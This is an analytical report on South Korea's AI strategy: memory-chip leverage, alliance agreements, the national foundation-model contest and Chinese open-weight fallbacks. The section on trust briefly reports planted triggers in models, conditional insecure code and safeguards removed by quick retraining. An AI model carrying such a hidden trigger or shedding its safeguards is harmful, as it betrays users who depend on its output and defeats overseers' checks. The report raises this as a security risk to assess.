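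The chips from the earlier state purchases can't fill much of the gap because several cloud companies house them in separate data centres, and a single training run needs chips that can exchange data almost instantly. A run on the new cluster would occupy all its chips for four months. The developers would need more chips for the experiments that come before a large run, and others to serve the finished model to users.

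## How much bargaining power do South Korea's memory chips give it?

South Korea's memory chips have earned it a lot of money, a place in the queue for Nvidia's processors and probably some protection from American tariffs. No publicly known deal has exchanged them for dependable access to American AI models. Such a deal would be hard to get, because Washington has more ways to hurt Korean chipmakers than Seoul has to hurt American AI companies without doing serious harm to South Korea.

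### Why AI chips need stacked memory

An AI chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights again, along with stored results from the text so far, as the Korean news site OhmyNews explained in an article on Chinese data centres. That sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second for one reader = memory speed ÷ data read per token

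Suppose the bank in Seoul runs a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, and the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes for every token. Memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second, the speed OhmyNews gives for one of Huawei's AI chips, allows 40 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token loan summary takes 25 seconds. Ordinary server memory delivers roughly half a terabyte a second, so the same summary would take more than three minutes. A chip can work on many customers' requests in each pass through the weights, but a faster processor wouldn't shorten the wait for any of them.

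Manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reach these speeds by stacking eight or more layers of DRAM, running wires vertically through the layers and placing the stack right beside the processor. The hard parts are stacking the layers reliably, removing heat, passing the customer's tests and then shipping in volume, according to The Korea Times' *What China's HBM catch-up should teach Korea* (2026). A buyer that loses one supplier therefore can't replace it within a few months.

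### Who makes it, and how scarce it is

Three companies make almost all of the world's HBM, and two of them are Korean. The revenue shares in the table come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), except for those in the last column, which come from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Company | HBM, April–June 2025 | HBM, April–June 2026 | All DRAM, July–September 2026 |
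|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (US) | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | – | – | 9% |

Samsung gained more of the HBM market than SK Hynix lost, which raised their combined share from 79% to 83%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead in 2027 because customers like HBM4, its newest generation.

Memory of every kind is scarce. Chipmakers have moved production to HBM, leaving less capacity for ordinary DRAM, and the contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, according to 박's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026). Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times that of a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4% since the second quarter. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), buyers are now competing for supply instead of negotiating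 over price, and the shortage should last because the main new factories won't open until 2028. HBM prices, by contrast, paused in 2026, but TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in 2027.

### What the boom has added to the Korean economy

South Korea exported a record $121.6 billion of goods in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Semiconductors made up $63 billion of that, up 265%, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026). Chips account for about three-quarters of the increase, and their share of exports was 52% for the month, compared with about a quarter in 2025. The Bank of Korea now expects the economy to grow 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*.

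Profits have grown even faster than sales, since most of the extra revenue comes from higher prices. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will together earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. If they divide it in the same proportions as their third-quarter sales, the two Korean firms would get about $1.3 trillion. The boom is also enriching CXMT, their weakest large rival, which kept 89.5% of its third-quarter revenue after production costs, according to 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026).

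South Korea's bargaining power depends on a few American buyers. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports a Bank of Korea finding that the industry relies increasingly on American technology giants' AI spending, even though Korean chip exports seem to be going to a wider range of countries. If those companies cut their spending, South Korea would lose growth, tax revenue and bargaining power at the same time.

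### The argument for trading memory for models

Lim Jong-in, the cybersecurity professor, urged Seoul to use its chips to win Washington's trust because, he told Nam, "no advanced AI model can operate without semiconductors". This implies that Washington would find it hard to leave out a country whose factories it needs. Lim expected that South Korea would also have to meet extremely rigorous cybersecurity standards.

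Jeong Hyung-gon of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy gave a more general reason in November. In *正念場を迎えた韓国半導体*, the Japanese version of his newspaper column, he argues that power lies with whoever holds technology that is hard to replace, wherever the factories are. He cites China's imports of chipmaking equipment. The American-made share fell from 18.6% in 2019–21 to 8.5% in 2023–25, but China bought more from Singapore and Malaysia, where American toolmakers have plants, so much of the technology probably stayed American. Jeong says HBM is South Korea's equivalent of that technology.

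Lee Jun-seok, a member of the National Assembly, sees limits to what South Korea can get from such a position. According to The Korea Times' *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity*, he told a newspaper panel that the United States will never share technology tied to its core interests, even with its closest allies, just as it sells the F-16 fighter but not the F-22. Anyone with a credit card can use most frontier models, so the comparison doesn't quite fit them. It fits Claude Mythos much better than the models a bank would use for loan summaries.

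### Could Seoul withhold memory?

Lim does not suggest threatening to withhold chips, but bargaining power usually depends on what a country could do if talks failed. South Korea could do very little without hurting itself more. Samsung and SK Hynix are private companies that want the sales, and their American customers pay record prices. South Korea earned $63 billion from chips in November, about a thousand times the $60.6 million that Koreans spent by card on AI services in February. AI models are worth more to Korean firms than they cost, but hardly enough to justify stopping the country's largest export.

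The companies have also promised much of their future output. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover at least half its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*. To hold back those chips, Seoul would have to make a Korean company break its contracts. Seoul also has no extra shipments to offer in return for access. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, points out in Kim's (2026) *Interview with Chris Miller* that HBM already flows disproportionately to the United States because that is where companies are building AI data centres.

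South Korea has been a target of this tactic. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three materials that Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japanese firms. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, and the Korean government paid domestic suppliers to develop substitutes. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after Seoul announced that a Korean foundation, not the Japanese companies, would compensate the forced-labour plaintiffs. That was a large concession to Tokyo, but it came almost four years after the controls began and after a change of president in Seoul. By then Japanese suppliers had lost part of the market. A Korean embargo on HBM would do more immediate damage than Japan's controls did, since no supplier has spare capacity, but it would also give every American buyer a reason to finance Micron.

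Micron has 18% of the HBM market and will have no new factories ready before 2028, so it could not replace the Korean firms today. But in an emergency, Washington could steer Micron's output to the most important American users. The Chinese firm CXMT may also reduce Korea's bargaining power over time. It planned to devote 20% of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2026, and industry sources estimate that more than 200 Korean engineers work there. American buyers are unlikely to depend on CXMT for AI chips, but its sales of ordinary memory could reduce the profits that fund Korean research. Software can also reduce the need for fast memory. Storing each of a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory speed the model needs, with some loss of accuracy.

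Washington has several ways to hurt the Korean chipmakers. Their factories depend on American equipment, and a December 2024 export-control rule already bars them from selling HBM to China without a licence, so they can't threaten to send their best chips there. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let both plants import American machinery, and has since approved their shipments a year at a time. If Seoul restricted HBM supplies, Washington could soon cut off new equipment to both plants.

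### What memory has bought so far

The closest thing to a trade came in July 2026, when President Lee Jae Myung brought Korean and American executives together in San Francisco. The companies announced partnerships worth $950 billion (Yi, 2026, *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*). SK Group signed a letter of intent with Nvidia worth more than $500 billion. SK Hynix is to develop HBM4 with Nvidia for the Vera Rubin systems, and SK Telecom is to receive Nvidia processors for Korean data centres of up to two gigawatts (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Nearly $1 trillion in deals*). Two gigawatts is about four times the power that the 260,000 chips promised in 2025 would need.

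A letter of intent is only a plan, and Nvidia sells processors to anyone it legally can. But when chips are scarce, a place in the queue is valuable to a large buyer, and SK's memory very likely helped it get one. The deal covers hardware but not access to models.

SK was also negotiating to supply memory to Anthropic. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to treat Korean customers well, but in June the obstacle was the US government. Anthropic had already let Samsung, SK Hynix and KISA into Project Glasswing. The Korean science ministry credited its continuing collaboration with Anthropic for KISA's place, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Enters the 'Semiconductor Security War'... Samsung, SK hynix Deploy Mythos*. Chips may have helped Samsung and SK Hynix, whose secrets attackers would like to steal, but KISA got in without making any. SK Telecom lost its place within days,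 even though it belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, the world's largest HBM maker.

The South Korean government isn't acting as though the summit settled the matter. Ha Jung-woo, who became the senior official on the presidential AI council in August, said at his first press conference that controls on the best models could return at any time (The Korea Times, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

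### Tariffs and the pressure to build in America

Memory chips have probably helped South Korea more in trade. Under a deal completed in November 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. Washington cut its general tariff on Korean goods, and its tariff on Korean cars, from 25% to 15%. The Supreme Court struck down the general tariffs in February 2026, but tariffs on cars and chips fall under a separate national-security law.

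In the 2025 deal, Washington said it intends to give South Korea terms on chips no worse than those it gives any later partner with at least as large a chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. South Korea has this written benefit because it is a big chip exporter. But Taiwan's January 2026 deal ties tariff-free chip exports to how much factory capacity Taiwanese firms build in America, so the same terms would push Samsung and SK Hynix to build there too.

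On 9 July, at Micron's site in New York, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to bring Samsung and SK Hynix to the United States to build memory plants. Kim Yong-beom, South Korea's presidential policy chief, replied that this was nothing new and that American technology firms care more about getting enough memory on time than about where it comes from, OhmyNews reported. SK Hynix has since considered a $45 billion investment in New York, which was meeting resistance by early November, according to *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026). The South Korean government wants the two companies to invest 800 trillion won in four new memory plants in the country's south-west.

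Global Times' *US pressure highlights need for Seoul to expand global chip partnerships* argues that the chip industry's importance may make it a target instead of giving Seoul more bargaining power. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in dividing the allies, but Lutnick's remarks support the point. Miller expects Washington to show some restraint, because high chip tariffs would make American data centres more expensive. He may be right while the shortage lasts. After that, each plant that Samsung or SK Hynix builds in America would give Washington less reason to hold back.

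### What the agreements commit anyone to

South Korea has also sought a secure position by joining American initiatives. Four texts and one set of talks bear on AI.

| Text or talks | What the participants undertook | If someone does not comply | On access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Prosperity Deal, 29 October 2025 | Washington and Seoul plan to cooperate on AI policy, research, AI exports and the protection of technology | No penalty | No guarantee |
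| Trade and investment deal, November 2025 | Korean investment in return for lower tariffs | Washington may raise tariffs if South Korea does not pay | Nothing |
| Pax Silica Declaration, 12 December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains and against unfair trade practices | No penalty | No guarantee |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | A shared definition of what to protect; plans for working groups | No penalty | One general phrase in the preamble |
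| Talks since 16 November 2026 | Nothing signed | – | Not among the reported topics |

The one text with a penalty is the one that obliges South Korea to pay.

The United States and six other countries signed the first Pax Silica text. In it, they promised a stable supply for the AI industry and a reduction in coercive dependencies, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The coalition had 24 members by its second summit, in June 2026. When governments and companies met there on 25 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still unavailable to Koreans. Ahn (2026) reports that Kim Jin-a, South Korea's second vice foreign minister, called for "a stable and predictable business environment", but does not say whether Kim brought up the models. Despite its membership, South Korea had received no notice of the cut-off and no exemption from it.

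Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration (full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026), which is separate from the "San Francisco AI Declaration" that President Lee presented in July. It defines sensitive technologies as the goods, software and knowledge behind AI supply chains whose theft or misuse would cause serious harm, and critical infrastructure as including ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories call protecting these technologies and infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and plan working groups on topics including supply chains and security. In the preamble, they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the rest of the text doesn't explain how to provide it.

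The declaration's definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to cover a frontier model that is good at hacking. Washington could therefore cite the declaration to justify the next restriction more easily than Seoul could cite it to object. Singapore also signed on 15 November, and four days later the American rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips there took effect.

The AI security working group could still agree on how an allied agency may apply for access to a restricted model, which would help KISA more than any of the texts so far.

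The talks that followed have been about business. On 16 November Kim Jin-a met Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, and the two governments have since explored joint projects in third countries, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul eyes third-country AI, chip projects through Pax Silica* reports. Washington is especially interested in places such as the Luzon Economic Corridor in the Philippines, to which it wants to move electronics manufacturing from China. Korean firms might build AI data centres alongside American ones, and Korean universities might join a Pax Silica training programme with a Stanford-led curriculum. The governments hope to continue the talks at an economic dialogue in Seoul around the end of the year. Korean companies could gain contracts abroad, but a data centre in a third country would not help the bank in Seoul if American models became unavailable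 again.

### What China could do in return

Lim, who favours using memory chips as leverage, also warns that China may retaliate, as it did over THAAD, an American missile-defence system that South Korea agreed to host in 2016. China never announced formal sanctions, but its authorities closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. Lotte, a Korean group, had provided the land for the system. Chinese travel agents also stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by almost half in 2017. Korean chip exports to China kept growing because Chinese factories needed the chips.

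That pattern suggests that memory also gives South Korea some protection against Beijing. South Korea's exports to China reached $30.6 billion in November 2026, more than its exports to the United States, and China would find it hard to refuse Korean chips during a shortage. Korean companies that don't make memory would be easier targets. In October 2025, China sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of helping a US investigation into Chinese shipping. It suspended the sanctions a month later.

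China's strongest tool is probably its control of materials. In 2024 it refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of the most common strong permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Korean makers of cars, motors and robots need those magnets. Beijing has already tightened its rare-earth export controls, and it could delay licences for Korean buyers without giving a reason.

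The San Francisco Declaration alone seems unlikely to provoke this. A person familiar with the text told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*) that it does not single out China, and nine other governments signed it. Joint projects that visibly move factories out of China would be more provocative, and Seoul's foreign ministry has been careful about them. In announcing the results of Kim Jin-a's trip, it said only that Helberg had proposed more collaboration between South Korean and American companies.

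## Could South Korea do without American models?

South Korea could do without American models for most office work, with some loss of quality, but not for the hardest programming, research and cybersecurity, because neither Korean models nor the openly published Chinese ones match the best American models at those tasks. "Sovereign AI" can mean building a model or only running one without another state's permission. South Korea can already run strong models on chips that Korean companies operate. Building a strong model is much harder, and the government has been trying to do so since 2025.

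### The national foundation model project

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies adapt to particular jobs. In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to build a Korean one that would perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry lends the competing teams chips, judges their models at each stage and drops the weakest until two remain.

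| Stage | What happened | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, August 2025 | The ministry chose LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI | 5 |
| First evaluation, January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI went out | 3 |
| Extra place, February 2026 | Motif Technologies joined | 4 |
| Second evaluation, August 2026 | Motif went out | 3 |
| Third evaluation, planned for February 2027 | One more team will go out | 2 |

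Each team had to train its model from scratch, and disputes over that rule dominated the first round. Naver's model used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers the language model can use, from Alibaba's Qwen, with the weights Alibaba had trained. Naver replied that the encoder was a standard, replaceable part and that it had built the core of the model itself. The ministry dropped Naver anyway. The head of another start-up accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model, but Upstage opened its training records to outside experts and stayed in.

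The ministry had planned to keep four teams but kept three because of the dispute, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). It then offered the fourth place to newcomers and to the teams it had just eliminated. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined. An official at one start-up told the newspaper that many people now saw the programme as "a contest of mutual accusations".

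Whether the ministry was right to drop Naver depends on the purpose of the contest. Alibaba's encoder did little to make Naver dependent, because Naver already had the weights and Alibaba couldn't take them back. But if the point was to teach Korean engineers to train every part of a model, the ministry had to insist that they do it. Dropping Naver also meant losing one of the few Korean companies with long experience of large models. The government still pays Naver Cloud to house many of the government's chips.

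Motif, a small start-up, lasted one round. Teams could earn 40 points on standard tests, 35 from experts and 25 from users (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). The four teams averaged 22.5 points on the tests, 28.8 from the experts and 17.6 from the users. They therefore earned 56% of the available points on the tests and 82% from the experts, but these percentages are only loosely comparable because the ministry converted the test results to its own scale. The gaps between first and last place were small, and a different team led each category. Motif did well on the tests but lost points on how useful its model was in practice.

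Critics also accused teams of tuning their models to the published tests. The ministry raised this with Artificial Analysis, whose index counted for 25 of the 40 test points, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Each received about 1,000 chips for the second half of 2026, which would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent.

### How far behind the Korean models are

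The August results can't show this, because the ministry released averages and kept each team's scores private. The clearest comparison on one test at one date is from January 2026, when LG's K-Exaone, which had just won the first round, scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then the leader, scored about 50, and the best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, about 42. K-Exaone had about 64% of the leader's score and about three-quarters of the Chinese model's. Ratios of index scores measure performance only roughly, but both are far below 95%.

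For October there is only an upper limit. On the version of the index from that month, the best open-weight model from any country scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The Korean teams published the weights of their first-round models. If their newer ones are open too, none of them can have scored more than 55% of the leader's total. (K-Exaone's 32 in January came from an earlier set of questions, so the two scores of 32 don't mean the same thing.)

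Model size accounts for part of the gap. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which the company says is the largest Korean model, has 519 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than five times as many. The Korean teams have also worked with about 1,000 chips each, too few to train a model near the size of the leading ones in a reasonable time.

The 95% target also rises as the leading model improves. A Korean model that scored 55 on 27 October would have met it, because the leading score that day was 58. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and the same Korean model would have had 85% of its score. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy". He blames the government, because American and Chinese AI was already advancing quickly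 when it set the target.

Koreans will soon be able to judge Korean models for themselves. The government's "AI for all" services, which run on these models, open on 15 December, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The 2027 budget bill set aside 250 billion won for the services. An official said this would rent about 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and serve 10 million people a day, 서 (2026) reported in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That works out to about 17 seconds of one chip's time per person per day. Because a chip can answer many people at once, this should be enough for questions and short drafts, but an agent that works for an hour on one person's tasks would use much more than that person's share.

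The services will be free, so if people stay with ChatGPT, quality and habit will be the likely reasons.

### The frontier programme

The ministry has concluded that the contest can't close the gap and plans a second, much larger project beside it. According to The Standard, the ministry plans to open a tender after parliament approves the 2027 budget, choose a winner perhaps as early as February, and start the project in March 2027. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.85 trillion for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data. The data would cost 0.8 won a token, or about 60 US cents for a page of 1,000 tokens. Text collected from the web costs far less, so the ministry presumably means licensed or specially written material.

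This time the government will buy shares instead of just giving support, so that the public gets part of any profit. Private investors are to add about 11 trillion won, which would bring the total to about 16 trillion won ($12 billion), according to 서 (2026) in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first planned to give the work to the two winners of the foundation model contest, but changed its mind because giving a company 10,000 chips instead of 1,000 would look like favouritism. An opposition member, Park Jeong-ha, objected that a single company with 16 trillion won of capital could become a privileged monopoly and that the government might pressure firms to invest in it. Bae said the ministry had not yet decided whether to set up a special company.

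In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still couldn't tell how the ministry would choose among them or what they stood to gain. The ministry had also not decided whether foreigners could invest.

Officials disagree about the goal. President Lee Jae Myung told parliament on 2 November that the money would produce a sovereign model with the world's highest performance, according to 世界新聞網's *韓砸35億元拚全球最高效主權AI模型 半導體榮景全民共享*. His vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, had called it unrealistic to compete as equals with America's richest companies. Ryu wants a model close to China's best open ones, which he thinks could solve many problems, as 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Ryu's goal fits the budget much better, since the planned chips would need about 110 days to train even a model of Grok 4's size.

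Planning for the programme seems to have started before Washington's cut-off in June. Nam reports that Ryu told reporters the competition had entered a new phase with the preview of Claude Mythos in April. Park asked in parliament about a draft budget that the ministry had sent to finance officials on 29 May, two weeks before the cut-off. If that draft already included the frontier programme, as his question implied, the plan was a response to American progress, and the cut-off later made it easier to defend.

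### Do the two tracks overlap?

The two winners of the foundation model contest will each get 1,000 chips throughout 2027. They may join the frontier programme or concentrate on models for particular industries. Bae argues that the two tracks meet different needs, since a factory or a hospital often needs a small, cheap and secure model that does one job well. He says the frontier model would be used for cybersecurity threats and scientific problems that smaller models can't handle.

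*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that experts are unconvinced by the strategy. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and ministries to use the new frontier model as soon as it exists, which would leave the foundation models without customers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the foundation project also began as an attempt at a frontier model. He wants the government to explain what the new model is for and to avoid buying the same datasets twice.

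Their criticism is more convincing for general-purpose use, where nobody will choose the weaker of two Korean models, than for specialised work. Developers often make small models by training them on a larger model's answers (distillation), and the winners could do this with the frontier model if the ministry required its owner to share it. Otherwise, the state would pay for two sets of engineers to solve many of the same problems.

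### Has parliament passed the money?

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports that the science ministry will get 29.7 trillion won. Of this, 9.4 trillion is for AI, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and training skilled people. SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* notes that the ministry's public explanation was only about two pages long. Neither article gives a separate figure for the frontier programme.

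The September bill included 3.85 trillion won for chips, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for a scheme to train AI researchers, a total of 4.675 trillion. The final amount of 4.6 trillion covers the same three purposes, so parliament seems to have approved almost all of the programme.

The ministry planned to open the tender as soon as the budget passed, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). If the winner could start a 110-day training run on 1 March 2027, it would finish in June. But the winner must first receive the chips and run smaller experiments, and after the main run it must train the model to follow instructions, so finishing the model before the end of 2027 would be fast.

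### What American companies spend

| Spending | Approximate sum |
|---|---|
| Chips for the three Korean foundation model teams, July–December 2026 | $90 million |
| Frontier programme, state investment | $3.5 billion |
| Frontier programme, state and private investment as planned | $12 billion |
| Anthropic's funding round of May 2026 | $65 billion |
| Capital spending planned by five American companies for 2026 | more than $700 billion |

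The five American companies will spend as much as the whole Korean state investment in less than two days, and as much as the combined public and private sum in about six. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because much of the American money pays for data centres that serve customers around the world, which South Korea doesn't need to train one model. The single Anthropic funding round that Woodward and Rogoyski cite is a closer comparison, and it was still more than five times the Korean total.

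The resources needed look less out of reach if South Korea's rival is a Chinese developer. In January 2025 DeepSeek, working under American chip restrictions, released a model that it claimed could rival the leading American ones at a fraction of their cost (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). DeepSeek had already spent years on research, and its often-quoted figure of under $6 million for a training run excluded that research and the purchase of the chips. A Korean team with 10,000 new chips would have better hardware than DeepSeek had then, but Chinese developers will also have made progress by the time it finishes.

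### The security model

The cybersecurity model that Bae promised by the end of 2026 will be an existing Korean model trained further on security data, which would normally consist of vulnerable code, the patches that fixed it and records of past attacks. The September budget bill funds security-specialised models and tools that detect AI hacking but sets no date, so the work will continue into 2027 whether or not a first version appears in December.

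A model of this kind could not replace Mythos. A model must understand a large program well to find a flaw that nobody has noticed, and extra security data adds little if the underlying model is mediocre at programming. Falling behind also matters a great deal in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from eighteen months earlier.

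A modest Korean model could still be useful. Most successful intrusions exploit ordinary failures such as unpatched software and default passwords, and the model could look for these in every Korean hospital and water company. The Korea Internet & Security Agency could also train it on confidential reports of Korean incidents, which the agency would be reluctant to send to an American company.

### Chinese open-weight models

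The other way to do without American models is to download someone else's, most likely a Chinese one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That figure is now old and averages over many kinds of task. Scores on the October index suggest that the gap is wider on difficult work.

Governments have measured the gap most carefully in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. They judged it the most capable open-weight model they had tested for finding and exploiting software flaws, but still well behind the best closed models. On one set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, while the strongest American models did about half the time. Kimi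 K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

KISA, South Korea's internet security agency, could keep a useful model on its own computers, where no government could switch it off, but a criminal gang could do the same. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it, and Gomes cites a British finding that retraining on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

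The July assessment's score for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is uncertain because it came from a single benchmark. Ordinary subscriptions to American models include safeguards that the testers had switched off, so for some security work, a Chinese model that allows the work may be more useful to a Korean company than a more capable American model whose safeguards block it.

### What a downloaded model secures

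Running an open-weight model takes far less equipment than training one. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each, and a standard Nvidia server with eight B200 chips has 1.44 terabytes of fast memory. The hypothetical bank in Seoul would need a second server to have enough memory left to process loan applications. It could therefore run the model on 16 chips, compared with 10,000 in the planned Korean training cluster.

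Those two servers protect the bank from a cut-off, a price rise or an unannounced change to the model, as long as they are in its own building or in a data centre that a Korean company runs. The November chip rule doesn't stop a Korean bank from running a Chinese model for its own staff, because the rule concerns computing power for Chinese companies.

The fallback model protects the bank only if the bank prepares. The bank should send it a small share of real applications each month, so that staff learn where it makes mistakes and the software connecting it to the loan files keeps working. A model left unused until a cut-off would probably fail in unexpected ways.

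### What it does not secure

**Future releases.** The bank can keep using the model it has downloaded, but that model will become outdated. Alibaba has already declined to publish Qwen4-Max's weights. Beijing could also restrict its companies' future models, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts have suggested it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. South Korea would then have swapped dependence on one foreign government for dependence on another. Dependence on China would be less severe in one respect, because a ban on new releases wouldn't stop the old models from running.

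**Trust.** In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app after finding that it passed users' data to a company linked to ByteDance. Running the model on South Korean servers avoids that problem, but its training remains hidden. The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code in 19% of ordinary cases and in about 27% when the request mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended result of political training. An intelligence service could plant such a trigger on purpose, and a customer would have trouble finding it. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training could fail to remove a planted trigger.

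There is little danger in having a Chinese model write loan summaries that a credit officer checks. KISA would be unwise to let a Chinese model write code for a power station, but it could use one to look for flaws that a person then confirms.

No American rule forbids a Korean company to run Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But after SK Telecom's removal from Project Glasswing, a company that wants to become a trusted partner might reasonably worry about how Washington would view Chinese software on its servers. Woodward and Rogoyski call the open-weight hedge "at once more capable and more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. SK Hynix, which sells to Nvidia, has much more to lose from American suspicion than a regional hospital does.

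Gomes points out that running a foreign model cheaply does not teach a country to train or adapt one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, a country that had only downloaded them would have to start from the beginning.

### The case for building at home

The industrial argument has some expert support. In the survey by KISDI, the government-funded institute, specialists rated AI models as currently the most competitive of the industry's nine layers, though at only 2.61 out of 5. They expected that score to rise to 3.30, and Son reports that KISDI recommended investing in models and cloud services first. Engineers who have trained a large model can also help any Korean company that wants to adapt one, whichever model it chooses.

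Language is a weaker reason than it was for South Korea to build its own models. Early American models split Korean text into many more tokens than the equivalent English, which made it slower and more expensive to process, but newer ones have narrowed the difference. Tens of millions of Koreans evidently find ChatGPT's Korean good enough. A Korean developer may still have an advantage with court records, medical notes and other material that can't leave the country.

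A domestic model should also improve South Korea's bargaining position. A ministry will get better terms from OpenAI if it can walk away from a bad contract, and Korean officials could more convincingly threaten to switch to a Korean model than to a Chinese one. The threat works only if the Korean model is good enough for the ministry's staff to tolerate.

The insurance argument depends most on the details. Under the same invented odds as before, the chance of an American cut-off is 2% each year, and keeping a Chinese model on the bank's own machines reduces the chance of having no model to about 0.2%. Adding an equally reliable Korean model would reduce it to about 0.02%, which would hardly justify spending billions of dollars.

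The answer changes if American and Chinese supply can fail together. Suppose that in half of all cut-offs Washington also pressed its allies to stop using Chinese models. With only the Chinese fallback, the bank would then have no model in about 1.1% of years. Adding a Korean fallback would reduce that to about 0.11%. These probabilities are invented. A Korean model is valuable as insurance mainly in a crisis between the United States and China that forces South Korea to give up both countries' models, so the government has to judge how likely such a crisis is.

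### The case against

South Korea would have to keep spending after 2027 to keep pace, because the cost of training a leading model at least doubles each year, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. If the state's share doubled each year too, it would rise from 4.7 trillion won in 2027 to 18.8 trillion in 2029, more than 2% of the current national budget. Chinese developers may find cheaper methods that a Korean team could copy, which would slow the increase. The government can pay for now, as it is putting 162.3 trillion won into a new fund. That money comes mainly from extra tax revenue from the memory-chip boom, which would shrink if American AI spending fell.

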